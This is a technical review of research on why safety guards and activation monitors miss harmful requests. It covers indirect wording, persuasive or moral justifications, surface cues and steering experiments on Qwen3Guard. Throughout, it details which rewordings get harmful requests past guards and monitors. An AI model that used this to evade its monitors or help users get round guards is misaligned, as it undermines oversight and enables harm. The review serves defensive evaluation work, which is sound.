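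Karne calculated recall separately for the requests that the target model, Gemma, answered and those it refused, because flagging a request that Gemma would refuse anyway prevents no harm.

Llama Guard 3 shows why this matters. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests and refused the other 307. The rates that Karne gives for each source collection imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged 95 of the 647, made up of 81 that Gemma refused and 14 that it answered. Its recall was then

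$$\text{on refused requests: } \frac{81}{307} = 0.26 \qquad \text{on answered requests: } \frac{14}{340} = 0.04$$

The first figure is 6.4 times the second. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 15% of requests overall, and 85% of those flags were on requests that Gemma was going to refuse.

| Guard | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.4 |
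| Qwen3Guard | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The title of Karne's paper says that safety monitors "mostly catch what the model already refuses". On indirect requests, that describes Llama Guard 3 well but gpt-oss-safeguard poorly. About 51% of the requests gpt-oss-safeguard flagged were ones that Gemma refused, but those made up 47% of the total, so it flagged them only slightly more often than the others. Its gap was larger on direct requests, where the ratio was 2.0. All four guards had a ratio above 1 at every level, and the gap narrowed but did not close at looser thresholds.

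The blunt level gives only a very imprecise estimate of this ratio, because Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests. Llama Guard 3 caught six of them and gpt-oss-safeguard caught five. The 95% confidence interval for gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio runs from 1.0 to 5.0, so the gap could be anywhere from nonexistent to very large.

Recall on answered requests also shows how many would leak, which the next table calculates from Karne's figures. A request counts as answered if any of the eight attempts got an answer, so a person who asked only once would succeed less often.

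| Leaks out of 647 requests | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B with no guard | 340 | 71 | 12 |
| With Llama Guard 3 | 326 | 46 | 6 |
| With Qwen3Guard | 251 | 22 | 3 |
| With WildGuard | 182 | 19 | 3 |
| With gpt-oss-safeguard | 152 | 43 | 7 |

The choice of guard hardly matters for blunt requests, because the model refuses nearly all of them by itself, but it matters a great deal for indirect requests. A buyer who compared flag rates on blunt requests would prefer Llama Guard 3 (94%) to gpt-oss-safeguard (76%), but Llama Guard 3 lets through more than twice as many indirect requests. Even the best of these systems lets through nearly a quarter of the indirect requests.

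Karne also found 344 requests for which Gemma gave no harmful help in any of eight attempts at the blunt version, but helped at least once when the wording was softer. For 284 of these, Gemma gave no help with the direct version either, and helped only with the indirect one. Of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153, WildGuard 177 and Qwen3Guard 245, while Llama Guard 3 let through 321.

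Qwen3Guard passed 290 of the 344 when its middle label, "controversial", was counted as unsafe, compared with 245 in the ordinary version. The same change greatly raised recall in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, but there false alarms could rise too. Karne held false alarms on ordinary prompts at 1%, so any setting that gives harmless prompts higher scores needs a higher threshold for flagging a prompt.

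### Whether the indirect requests were milder

A critic could say that an indirect request is just a milder one. Someone who asks vaguely may want only general information, in which case the model should answer and the guard should allow the request.

To test this, Karne graded the answers against the original request instead of the softened one. Two automatic graders, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people also read 200 of the answers without knowing that the model might have received a softer version. One judged that all 198 answers they rated gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form, and the other judged the same of 194 out of 200. Softened requests therefore usually got the help that the original requests had failed to get.

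This answers the objection for the model, but less decisively for the guards. An input guard receives only the text of the request. The people who confirmed that the intent was unchanged saw all three versions side by side, and the language models that did so were shown the original. Neither check shows whether a reader with only the indirect version would have recognised its aim.

The wordings also differ in how much evidence of harm they give. A blunt version may say that the act is illegal or whom it will hurt, while an indirect one may include an innocent-sounding context. Some of the drop in flag rates could therefore be a reasonable response to weaker evidence. Some indirect requests may be as ambiguous as the question that the grandson and the bank employee could both ask. Karne tested only the screening of requests, not output guards, which would also process the reply.

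A retrained version of Qwen3Guard caught most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while flagging only about 1% of harmless indirect prompts. The text must therefore contain some usable signs of harm, so weaker evidence is probably not the whole explanation. However, the harmless prompts in that check were rewordings of ordinary requests. Innocent questions about fraud or weapons, which the check did not include, would be much harder to separate from the harmful requests.

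Differences in severity could also distort the comparison between answered and refused requests. If Gemma answers the mild requests and guards flag the severe ones, recall will be lower on answered requests even if wording has no effect. Karne therefore split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards combined, recall in every category was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88.

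Fraud and other non-violent crime, the category closest to everyday wrongdoing, had 121 requests. Gemma answered 69% of the indirect versions of these requests, the highest share of any category, compared with 52% for violence and weapons. The category's combined ratio was 1.27.

These categories are broad, so severity could still vary within them. In a few cases, guards also caught answered requests more often than refused ones, as WildGuard did by a slight margin for cybercrime. Differences in severity between requests don't affect the comparison of flag rates across the three levels, because the same 647 requests appear at each level. The fall in detection with indirect wording is therefore better established than the claim that guards do worst on the requests the model answers.

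### Other models and rewordings

Karne repeated the experiment with a second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It answered more requests than the first model at every level, answering 482 indirect requests, 114 direct ones and 27 blunt ones. It refused 470 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer, and each guard passed between 195 and 422 of these. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard passed the fewest, and a grader rated the model's answers to 186 of those 195 requests harmful.

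The ratio of recall on indirect requests the model refused to recall on those it answered ranged from 3.4 for Llama Guard 3 to 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught both groups equally often. The gap therefore depends on both the guard and the model it protects. This replication shows that the model's behaviour was not peculiar to Gemma, but it adds no new evidence about how guards respond to wording, because it used the same requests and guard verdicts.

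*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) provides independent evidence from a test of 15 chat models. The test used 1,712 harmful requests that earlier researchers had reworded using techniques such as misspellings, dialect, persuasive arguments and jailbreak-style text. It also included 536 harmless requests reworded to look suspicious, so a guard could not do well just by flagging odd or alarming language. Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on a more conventional test set (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.81 on the reworded one.

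Mishra and colleagues set Llama Guard 3's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as each chat model refused, typically 4.5%. The guard then caught about 40% of the harmful requests, while the models refused about 32%. It caught 19% of the harmful requests that the models answered, and its recall was 4.2 times as high on those they refused. This resembles Karne's finding for the same guard, although the different rewordings and looser threshold make the exact figures hard to compare.

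The 19% figure has a serious weakness because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer whenever it contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals phrased differently from those on the list. The figure therefore mostly covers requests that drew no clear refusal rather than requests that led to harm. Karne's labels are more reliable here because they rest on a judgment of each reply's content.

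All of Karne's requests were single messages in English. Results could differ in other languages, in long conversations, or when the target model can act as well as write. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) offers some evidence on language and action, though only for chat models without a separate guard. Kim wrote 52 harmful tasks in Korean, each in six versions that differed in cues such as politeness, authority and urgency.

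When three Qwen3 models could reply only in text, Kim detected no unsafe responses to any form of the request. When the models could use simulated tools, such as file access and data transfer, they sometimes broke safety rules, and how often depended on the form. The largest model's rate ranged from 2% to 15%. In some cases a model refused in its text reply but still carried out the unsafe action. A test of text replies alone could therefore miss an effect of wording.

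The size of that effect is uncertain. In the tool test, the models also received a label naming the form of the request, so Kim could not separate the wording's effect from the label's. In follow-up tests with matched controls, the differences for the form with the highest rates were not statistically significant.

### Harm outside the request

Some requests give little or no sign of harm on their own, so a guard would miss the problem even if wording did not affect its verdict. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that Llama Guard 3 was only slightly better than chance at recognising harmful tasks split into innocuous-looking parts, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreaks*, found that harmless-looking questions to which a wrong answer could be dangerous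 passed an input filter more easily than jailbreak prompts did. A filter is right to pass a sincere safety question, so only a check of the reply could catch a dangerous answer.

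## Tests of requests that carry a moral justification

No published study appears to have measured how often a separate guard misses harmful requests because they include a moral justification, such as a grandson's claim that taking his grandmother's savings only evens things out. The closest evidence comes from tests of guards on other kinds of persuasion, studies of chat models that answer moral questions, and attempts to detect moral arguments in ordinary text.

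A direct test would need blunt and indirect versions of every harmful request, each with and without a moral reason. It would also need harmless requests with the same moral reasons attached. Without them, a guard that flagged every mention of fairness or duty would appear to perform very well. Karne's three versions of each request varied only in explicitness.

### Guards and persuasive wording

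The closest result for a guard comes from another test, in which Karne ran an unmodified Qwen3Guard on 24 outside sets of harmful requests, again with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The guard caught 8% of the persuasively worded requests and 68% of the requests in three sets that Karne groups as adversarial, which contain jailbreak-style prompts and harmful messages from real users.

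The persuasive requests come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether chat models refuse potentially unsafe requests. It has 440 of these requests, ten on each of 44 topics, and rewords each one in 20 ways. Five of the rewordings use persuasion: logical appeal, authority endorsement, expert endorsement, evidence-based persuasion and misrepresentation.

None of these five types is specifically moral. Evidence and endorsements make a request seem credible rather than morally right. Authority endorsement borrows the credibility of a respected source, whereas the authority foundation in moral foundations theory concerns obedience and respect owed to superiors. A logical appeal could include a moral premise, and a misrepresentation could include a pretended good cause, but Karne reports a single average for the five types, so any effect of moral content can't be isolated.

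The 68% is also a poor yardstick for the 8%, because the adversarial sets contain different requests. A fairer comparison is with the other versions of the same 440 requests. Sixteen of the 24 sets are SORRY-Bench requests without persuasion: the original wording, six writing styles, five translations and four ciphers. Karne gives the guard's average recall on all 24 sets as 0.442. If the group figures are simple averages too, its recall on those sixteen was

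$$\frac{24(0.442) - 5(0.081) - 3(0.682)}{16} \approx 0.51$$

The guard caught 51% of these requests in other forms and 8% in persuasive form. Some SORRY-Bench topics, such as legal advice, fall outside most guards' policies, which probably lowers recall on every form. That can't explain the gap, since the topics are the same across forms.

Persuasion may not fully explain the misses either. Rewriting a request to be persuasive may also make its aim less explicit, and SORRY-Bench does not measure explicitness. When Karne retrained the guard on requests that varied only in directness, its recall on persuasive requests rose, which suggests that indirect wording accounts for some of the misses.

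*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested non-moral excuses. When five general language models, prompted to act as judges, and one commercial judge screened harmful requests, the excuses reversed at most 6% of correct blocks. That effect is hard to tell from noise, because the language models changed between 4% and 9% of their verdicts when they received the same input again. However, one excuse made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

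Llama Guard 3 was not among the six systems that screened harmful requests. In the phishing test, it initially flagged only 52 of 100 emails, so the 62% is about 32 emails. Detecting phishing is also an unusual task for it, because no single phrase makes an email fraudulent. The two results do not show whether an excuse would have much effect on a dedicated guard that screens ordinary chat requests.

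### How chat models respond to justified requests

Researchers have much more data on chat models, which answer many more requests when the wording is persuasive. GPT-4o answered 30% of the original SORRY-Bench requests, 82% of those reworded with evidence-based persuasion and 95% of those reworded with misrepresentation. Across the eight chat models that Xie and colleagues tested on the rewordings, the rate rose by an average of about 27 percentage points for evidence-based persuasion and about 45 for misrepresentation, with the other three types of persuasion in between. Turning a request into a question had a much smaller effect, with changes ranging from −13 to +2 points.

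Measurement error could explain a little of this. Xie and colleagues noticed that a reply to a persuasive request sometimes contains a list that looks like compliance but gives no real help. They trained their scoring model partly on replies to reworded requests, which should reduce the problem.

Those eight models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer chat model shows the same pattern. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that this model, with its default settings, answered 59% of the requests that included a logical appeal, compared with an average of 25% across the benchmark's rewordings.

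In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) found that moral justification weakened chat models' refusals. They also found that the harmful requests in three common test sets violated some moral foundations more often than others.

### How stable models' moral verdicts are

A guard has to read moral appeals without being swayed by them, so it matters how easily irrelevant cues change a language model's moral verdicts. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine chat models two-option questions, some factual and some moral. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark about everyday morality, duty, justice and virtue. The models answered each question first without a nudge and then with one. A nudge was a remark that experts or most people favoured one of the options, with no argument for it. Half of the nudges favoured the benchmark's answer and half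 favoured the other option. The experiment produced 972,000 nudged responses.

The table gives the averages for the strongest nudges.

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any nudge | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a misleading nudge | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge | 40.2% | 36.8% |

The models followed good nudges more often than bad ones on factual questions, but followed both about equally on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

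The first row of the table weakens that conclusion. With two options, 50.3% is about what guessing would give, and all nine models scored between 48% and 53%. If a model's first answer is unrelated to the benchmark's, a nudge against that answer is about equally likely to count as helpful or misleading, so the two rates would be nearly equal however the model responded to the nudge. Scores this low, even for GPT-4o, also make it unclear whether the reformatted questions measured moral knowledge at all.

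This objection doesn't change the size of the effect. A bare statement that other people disagreed reversed more than a third of moral verdicts. The rate at which models abandoned correct answers ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o mini. Kim and Flanigan write that all nine models gave up correct moral answers more often than correct factual ones, but their table shows this for only seven. Asking the models to reason before answering made them follow both kinds of nudge more often.

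Emotional cues have a similar effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on moral situations, adding a positive or negative emotion without changing the action. The models judged actions more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and the added emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. More capable models were less susceptible. Real pleas for help often combine a moral reason with distress or affection, so a test of moral appeals would need to control for emotion too.

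### When models resist a moral instruction

Other work shows models being too rigid. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas in which every option had a moral downside. The models first chose an action without guidance, then chose again after receiving an explicit ranking of values. For example, one ranking put minimizing the number of people harmed first, while another put avoiding direct physical harm above that.

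Singh and colleagues sorted the results by whether the model picked the action that the ranking required:

| Result | Without the ranking | With the ranking | Share of cases, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by default | Right | Right | 24–28% |
| Correctable | Wrong | Right | 47–60% |
| Uncorrectable | Wrong | Wrong | 14–27% |

The share of uncorrectable cases ranged from 14.0% for Mistral Small to 27.4% for Command-R 7B. In these cases, the models tended to avoid harm. When pulling a lever would kill one person but save five, all ten models pulled it in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing a person to their death, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of the runs, even under a ranking that called for the push.

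The instruction gave a moral reason for causing harm, and the models often ignored it, which is nearly the opposite of giving in to a moral argument. A guard with the same tendency might be good at disregarding the grandson's excuse. But it might also block the daughter who asks whether she may secretly move her mother's savings to protect them from swindlers, because her question combines an alarming act with a good reason.

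Some failures were less principled. In one dilemma, Command-R 7B was required to put human safety above robots but chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots. It argued that the robots could help with future rescues. The reply used the language of human safety while violating that value, so a model's moral reasoning should not be judged by its vocabulary.

*CORDA* is limited evidence about current systems because it includes no frontier models, some failures may come from how the rankings were phrased, and famous trolley problems probably appear in the models' training data.

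### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that argues well about ethics is harder to mislead. Working at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model, they took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model argue each one from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, compared them in pairs for the quality of the argument, and received a reward based on which ones won.

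The training made the model more decisive on ambiguous moral questions. Swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its judgment did not improve. On 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%. It sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and its accuracy at finding the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

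The rise in accepted framing is small, and the model scored its own replies. When a larger model scored the same replies, the increase was 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). The two scorers agreed only weakly on individual replies, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once.

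The steady 45% may matter more for guards than the small rise, because an input guard receives only the user's account of events. If the grandson writes that his grandmother cheated him, the guard does not have her account, and a model that tends to favor the narrator will tend to accept his.

### What this means for guards

These findings matter for guards because most recent guards are language models, often related to the chat models in the studies. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, which abandoned 38% of its correct moral answers in Kim and Flanigan's test. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, whose smaller version refused 19% of the prompts in *CORDA*, far more than any other model tested. A guard could inherit this behavior from the model it was built from.

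A guard may well not inherit them intact. Developers train chat models partly on which replies people prefer, which may encourage agreement with the user. They train guards to reproduce labels, which doesn't reward such agreement. The task also differs, because Kim and Flanigan asked models what is right, while a guard with a fraud policy only needs to decide whether a message asks for help with fraud.

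Moral judgment matters more when the policy is vague. A guard that uses NVIDIA's Nemotron list has to decide what counts as "Immoral/Unethical", and a persuasive reason could plausibly change its answer. A policy that makes exceptions for context, such as education or fraud prevention, also requires the guard to weigh the user's stated purpose.

Even if guards did inherit these habits, they might err in either direction. Results on nudges and framing suggest that a guard might pass harmful requests that come with a persuasive justification, while *CORDA* suggests that it might block harmless ones that mention direct harm.

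### Recognising a moral appeal

A guard that treats moral appeals as a special case must first recognise them. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied how hard this is in German texts, including parliamentary debates, letters to newspapers, court reports and Wikipedia discussions. They define a moralization as an argument with three parts: a moral value, a demand, and a link that uses the value to support the demand. An example is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals."

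Moral vocabulary alone is a poor guide to whether a passage moralizes. Becker and colleagues used a dictionary of about 3,000 morality-related words to find passages, and most of the 11,503 passages in the final collection were not moralizations. For example, a report that researchers had collected data on child poverty contains a morally loaded phrase but no demand. A filter that searched for words like "justice" or "duty" would often flag such passages by mistake.

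In 47% of the moralizations, the reader had to infer the demand. For example, a writer who points out that women still earn less than men, although the constitution guarantees equality, is asking for equal pay without saying so.

Becker and colleagues then gave the task to five language models, using seven different prompts with each. On a sample of 150 passages, the models labelled 59% as moralizations on average. Experts labelled 38% and student assistants 23% to 24%, although everyone had the same detailed instructions. Moral words in neutral texts often caused the models' false positives. The models missed moralizations most often because they failed to detect the demand, especially when it was implicit.

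The models scored lowest at marking the exact words that expressed a value, with an F1 of 0.20 at best under strict matching. They were fairly good at putting the demand into words. Two people rated the models' versions for 73 moralizing passages 4.27 out of 5 on average, with no notable difference between stated and implied demands. The models seem to have more trouble noticing that a passage makes a demand at all.

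An explicit request removes much of this difficulty for a guard, because the user states the demand. The grandson who says he means to trick his grandmother has supplied both the demand and the value, and the guard only needs to classify the demand. If he instead describes how unfairly she has treated him and asks an innocent-sounding question about loans, the guard has to infer what he wants before it can identify what the complaint is meant to justify. An indirect request with a moral reason could therefore be harder to classify than either feature alone would suggest, but nobody seems to have tested this.

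The collection would be a limited source of training data for such a guard. It contains public argument instead of requests to a chatbot, and its annotations cover only German. Its value labels are also unbalanced, with 38% for care and harm together, 29% for fairness and cheating, and 5% for authority and subversion. Training on it would give a guard few examples of appeals to obedience or respect for rank, so the guard would probably recognise them less well.

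## What guards and chat models respond to internally

Guards flag fewer harmful requests when the wording is indirect, and a few studies have looked inside the models for the reason. The clearest result is that blunt wording by itself pushes one guard, Qwen3Guard, towards a verdict of unsafe, though it also uses other evidence of harm. None of these studies examined what happens inside a guard when a request comes with a moral reason.

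### Finding and testing a direction

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. To look for a signal of harm in these numbers, researchers record the activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, which captures how the numbers tend to differ when the text is harmful. A new prompt's reading is how far its activations lie along that direction:

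$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad \text{reading}(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot d/\lVert d\rVert - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here h(x) is the prompt's activations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement over ordinary prompts. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would matter. If ordinary prompts averaged 1 on that number with a standard deviation of 0.5, a prompt with activations (2.5, 4) would have a reading of +3.

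A high reading shows only that a prompt resembles the harmful set. The resemblance may come from vocabulary, and it may not influence the verdict. To test for influence, researchers change the activations without changing the text and check whether the output changes. They can add a direction to the activations (steering) or replace some of them with activations from another prompt (patching).

### How the harm reading changes with wording

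Karne built a harm direction for the target model, Gemma-4-31B, and two of the guards, and took a reading at the end of each of the 647 harmful requests in all three wordings. The table shows the average over all requests, calculated from Karne's separate averages for the requests Gemma answered and those it refused. The last column gives the reading that only 1% of ordinary prompts exceed.

| Average harm reading | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Exceeded by 1% of ordinary prompts |
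|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Each model has its own scale, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. The reading fell in all three models as the wording softened. The larger drop came between the direct and indirect versions, as did most of the drop in flag rates.

The signal weakens in both the guard and the target model on the same requests. Gemma answered 344 requests only when they were worded more softly. From the blunt version to the one Gemma answered, the average reading fell by 3.8 in Gemma and by 2.1 in Qwen3Guard. This overlap helps explain why guards do worst on the requests that the target model answers.

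The reading explains more of the verdict for Llama Guard 3 than for Qwen3Guard. Applied to Llama Guard 3's readings, a rule that flagged every request above the value in the last column would catch 3% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, close to the 4% that the guard flagged. For Qwen3Guard, the rule would catch 13%, half of the 26% that the guard flagged, so Qwen3Guard must also use information that this direction doesn't capture.

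Indirect wording gives weaker evidence of harm, so a lower reading is not necessarily a mistake. The readings alone don't show whether a guard is reacting to tone or responding sensibly to that weaker evidence.

### Shifting a guard towards bluntness

Steering gets closer to an answer because it leaves the text, and so the evidence in it, unchanged. Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests. Karne then added this difference to the guard's activations for indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered. A full step equals the average distance between an indirect version and its blunt counterpart.

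| Share of requests flagged | No shift | A fifth of a step | Half a step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards bluntness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Same shift, harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Bluntness shift learned from harmless text | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random shift of the same size | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The last three rows are controls. The random shift had almost no effect, which rules out the explanation that any large disturbance would disrupt a guard.

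Blunt versions have higher harm readings, so the shift towards bluntness partly overlaps with the harm direction and could have worked just by adding a harm signal. When Karne removed the overlap, the guard's harm reading moved by 0.2 at most, yet the flag rate still rose to 57% at half a step. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on the harm direction. Karne notes that information about harm may also lie elsewhere in the activations, since models seem to spread safety behaviour over several directions.

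The most telling control used harmless text. Karne had a language model rewrite 450 ordinary prompts at the same three levels of bluntness and measured the shift between those versions. This shift made the guard flag nearly as many requests as the original shift did, and at half a step it raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5, about as much as the original. Inside Qwen3Guard, then, greater bluntness resembles greater harm even when bluntness is measured on harmless text.

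Karne weakened this control slightly by reusing the rewriting instructions written for harmful requests, which call for charged vocabulary at the blunt level. Some of the blunt harmless prompts may therefore sound alarming as well as direct, in which case the shift would reflect both qualities.

Karne describes the steering results as consistent with the other findings, but not as proof of them. The experiment tested one guard, used one method of finding directions, and changed eight layers at once.

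### Alarming phrases and other surface cues

A guard could also respond more to a particular phrase than to the whole request. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Reconstructed* by revealing XSTest prompts a tenth at a time, from left to right, and recording each guard's estimate that the text was unsafe. The estimates from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming fragment appeared. In a worked example about credit card details, moving the phrase within the sentence could also change the verdict.

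A sudden jump in a guard's score can be correct. XSTest prompts are short, and one phrase often carries most of the meaning. Someone who reads "how do I trick my grandmother out of her" has good reason to be suspicious before reaching the last word. The jump is a fault only if the score stays high after later words make the request harmless, or if the phrase would have the same effect in any context. Lek and colleagues plot the jumps but don't report how often they led to a wrong verdict. They were also presenting their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, whose scores rose more smoothly.

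*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a shortcut, although it concerns how guards check replies. The researchers found a surface cue that appeared almost only in replies labelled harmless in two datasets used to train guards. When they added the cue to otherwise unchanged harmful replies in one test set, seven guards passed an average of 16.4% of them. Suppressing a small set of internal components linked to the cue reduced the rate to 3.4% and left the guards' performance on unaltered replies about the same.

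This experiment shows that a superficial feature can decide a verdict, and it shows this more directly than the score jumps do because it changed the internals of several guards. It also suggests that a guard can learn style instead of content when a style of wording appears under only one label in the training data. Guards could have learned to associate blunt wording with harm in the same way, since most harmful requests in standard datasets state their aim openly.

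Guards that write out their reasoning may behave similarly. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a 2026 paper that introduces a guard called LeanGuard, reports that a reasoning guard's activations already pointed to the final verdict before the guard had written anything, and that the reasoning barely changed those activations. The written explanation may therefore reveal little about which features of the request produced the verdict.

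### What drives refusal in chat models

Chat models provide separate evidence on whether safety decisions draw on moral knowledge. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgment inside OLMo-3-7B, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. The study did not test any guards.

Reblitz-Richardson first located the model's moral representations by comparing its activations on morally loaded and neutral text taken from short stories, fables and statements about everyday conduct. The main test then used 42 matched pairs of requests. One request in a pair might be for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help keeping honest accounts.

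For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's processing of the other and measured how far its internal scores for refusal and moral disapproval moved. Copying all the activations gave the full effect, and copying only the part along the moral directions showed how much of that effect depended on moral content.

| Moral directions copied | Share of full effect on moral judgment | Share of full effect on refusal |
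|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

As the copied part grew, it accounted for more and more of the moral judgment, but the share of refusal it accounted for levelled off at about a quarter, so roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, and that the model has moral knowledge that it doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse.

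Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect, so most of what drives refusal in this model remains unidentified. The contrast with moral judgment is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. The test measured internal scores, not actual refusals. OLMo-3 seldom refuses, and it declined only about 17% of the most serious requests in a graded set.

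Results differed in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content broadly. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but with too few pairs for a firm conclusion. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refusal resembled the harm direction much more than the moral ones, but Reblitz-Richardson reports only a correlation. He treats OLMo-3 as the one causal test and uses the other three models to check how far the result extends.

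These findings about chat models can't be assumed to hold for guards from the same model family. Llama Guard 3 shares its base model with Llama 3.1 8B, the chat model with the broadest moral input, yet the guard caught the fewest indirect requests of the four that Karne tested. The mismatch may arise because moral representations and refusal form at different stages of training. In OLMo-3, the moral representations were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Refusal arose mostly in the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. If other models develop in the same way, a guard built from a pretrained model starts out with moral representations, and its training on labelled examples determines whether its verdict uses them.

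There is less evidence on sincere moral questions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) recorded which of the model's neurons stood out on 54 moral prompts and interpreted them using automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to. About 5% of these neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and they ranked higher when the prompt was a trolley problem, with a concrete choice over lives. Many of the other prominent neurons had descriptions that matched the setting of the story. The study did not alter the activations, so it can't show whether either kind of neuron affected the answer.

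### Monitors that read a chat model's activations

Developers can also try to detect harm by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the target model's activations. A probe takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. It might detect harm that the model represents internally but does not act on.

Karne tested two probes and Latent Guard, a method that compares a prompt's activations with those of typical harmful and harmless prompts. The three monitors caught 66% to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. Latent Guard applies a threshold to the harm reading described above, so it misses requests with a low reading.

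Mishra and colleagues tested whether such monitors catch more than the model's own refusals do. They compared 38 versions of the monitors with the refusals of their 15 chat models on the reworded requests. They again set each threshold so that the monitor flagged harmless prompts at the same rate as the model refused them.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The chat model's own refusals | 32% |
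| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Simple probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

At the end of the request, Latent Guard did worse than the refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. The probe and a classifier with no access to the activations both did about as well as the refusals.

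The 44% may not be a real improvement, because activations just before the reply also reflect the answer the model is about to give. To find out which signal a monitor was using, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one chat model refused and another answered. If a monitor simply tracks its own model's decision, its scores should be higher for the prompts that model refused. Their measure of this is 0 when two models' monitors rank the prompts identically, and it reached 0.45 for the models' own probability of starting a refusal. For Latent Guard, it was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

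Of the 38 monitors, every one that clearly outperformed the refusals tracked the model's decision to answer or refuse. Such a monitor can warn early of a refusal, but it is little help in checking a request that the model is willing to answer. Part of its advantage over the refusals also comes from refusals that the fixed list of phrases missed.

Mishra and colleagues think Karne's explanation, that explicitness drives both detection and refusal, fits monitors that read the end of the request. They argue that monitors that read just before the reply share the model's blind spots for a simpler reason, which is that they read the model's decision.

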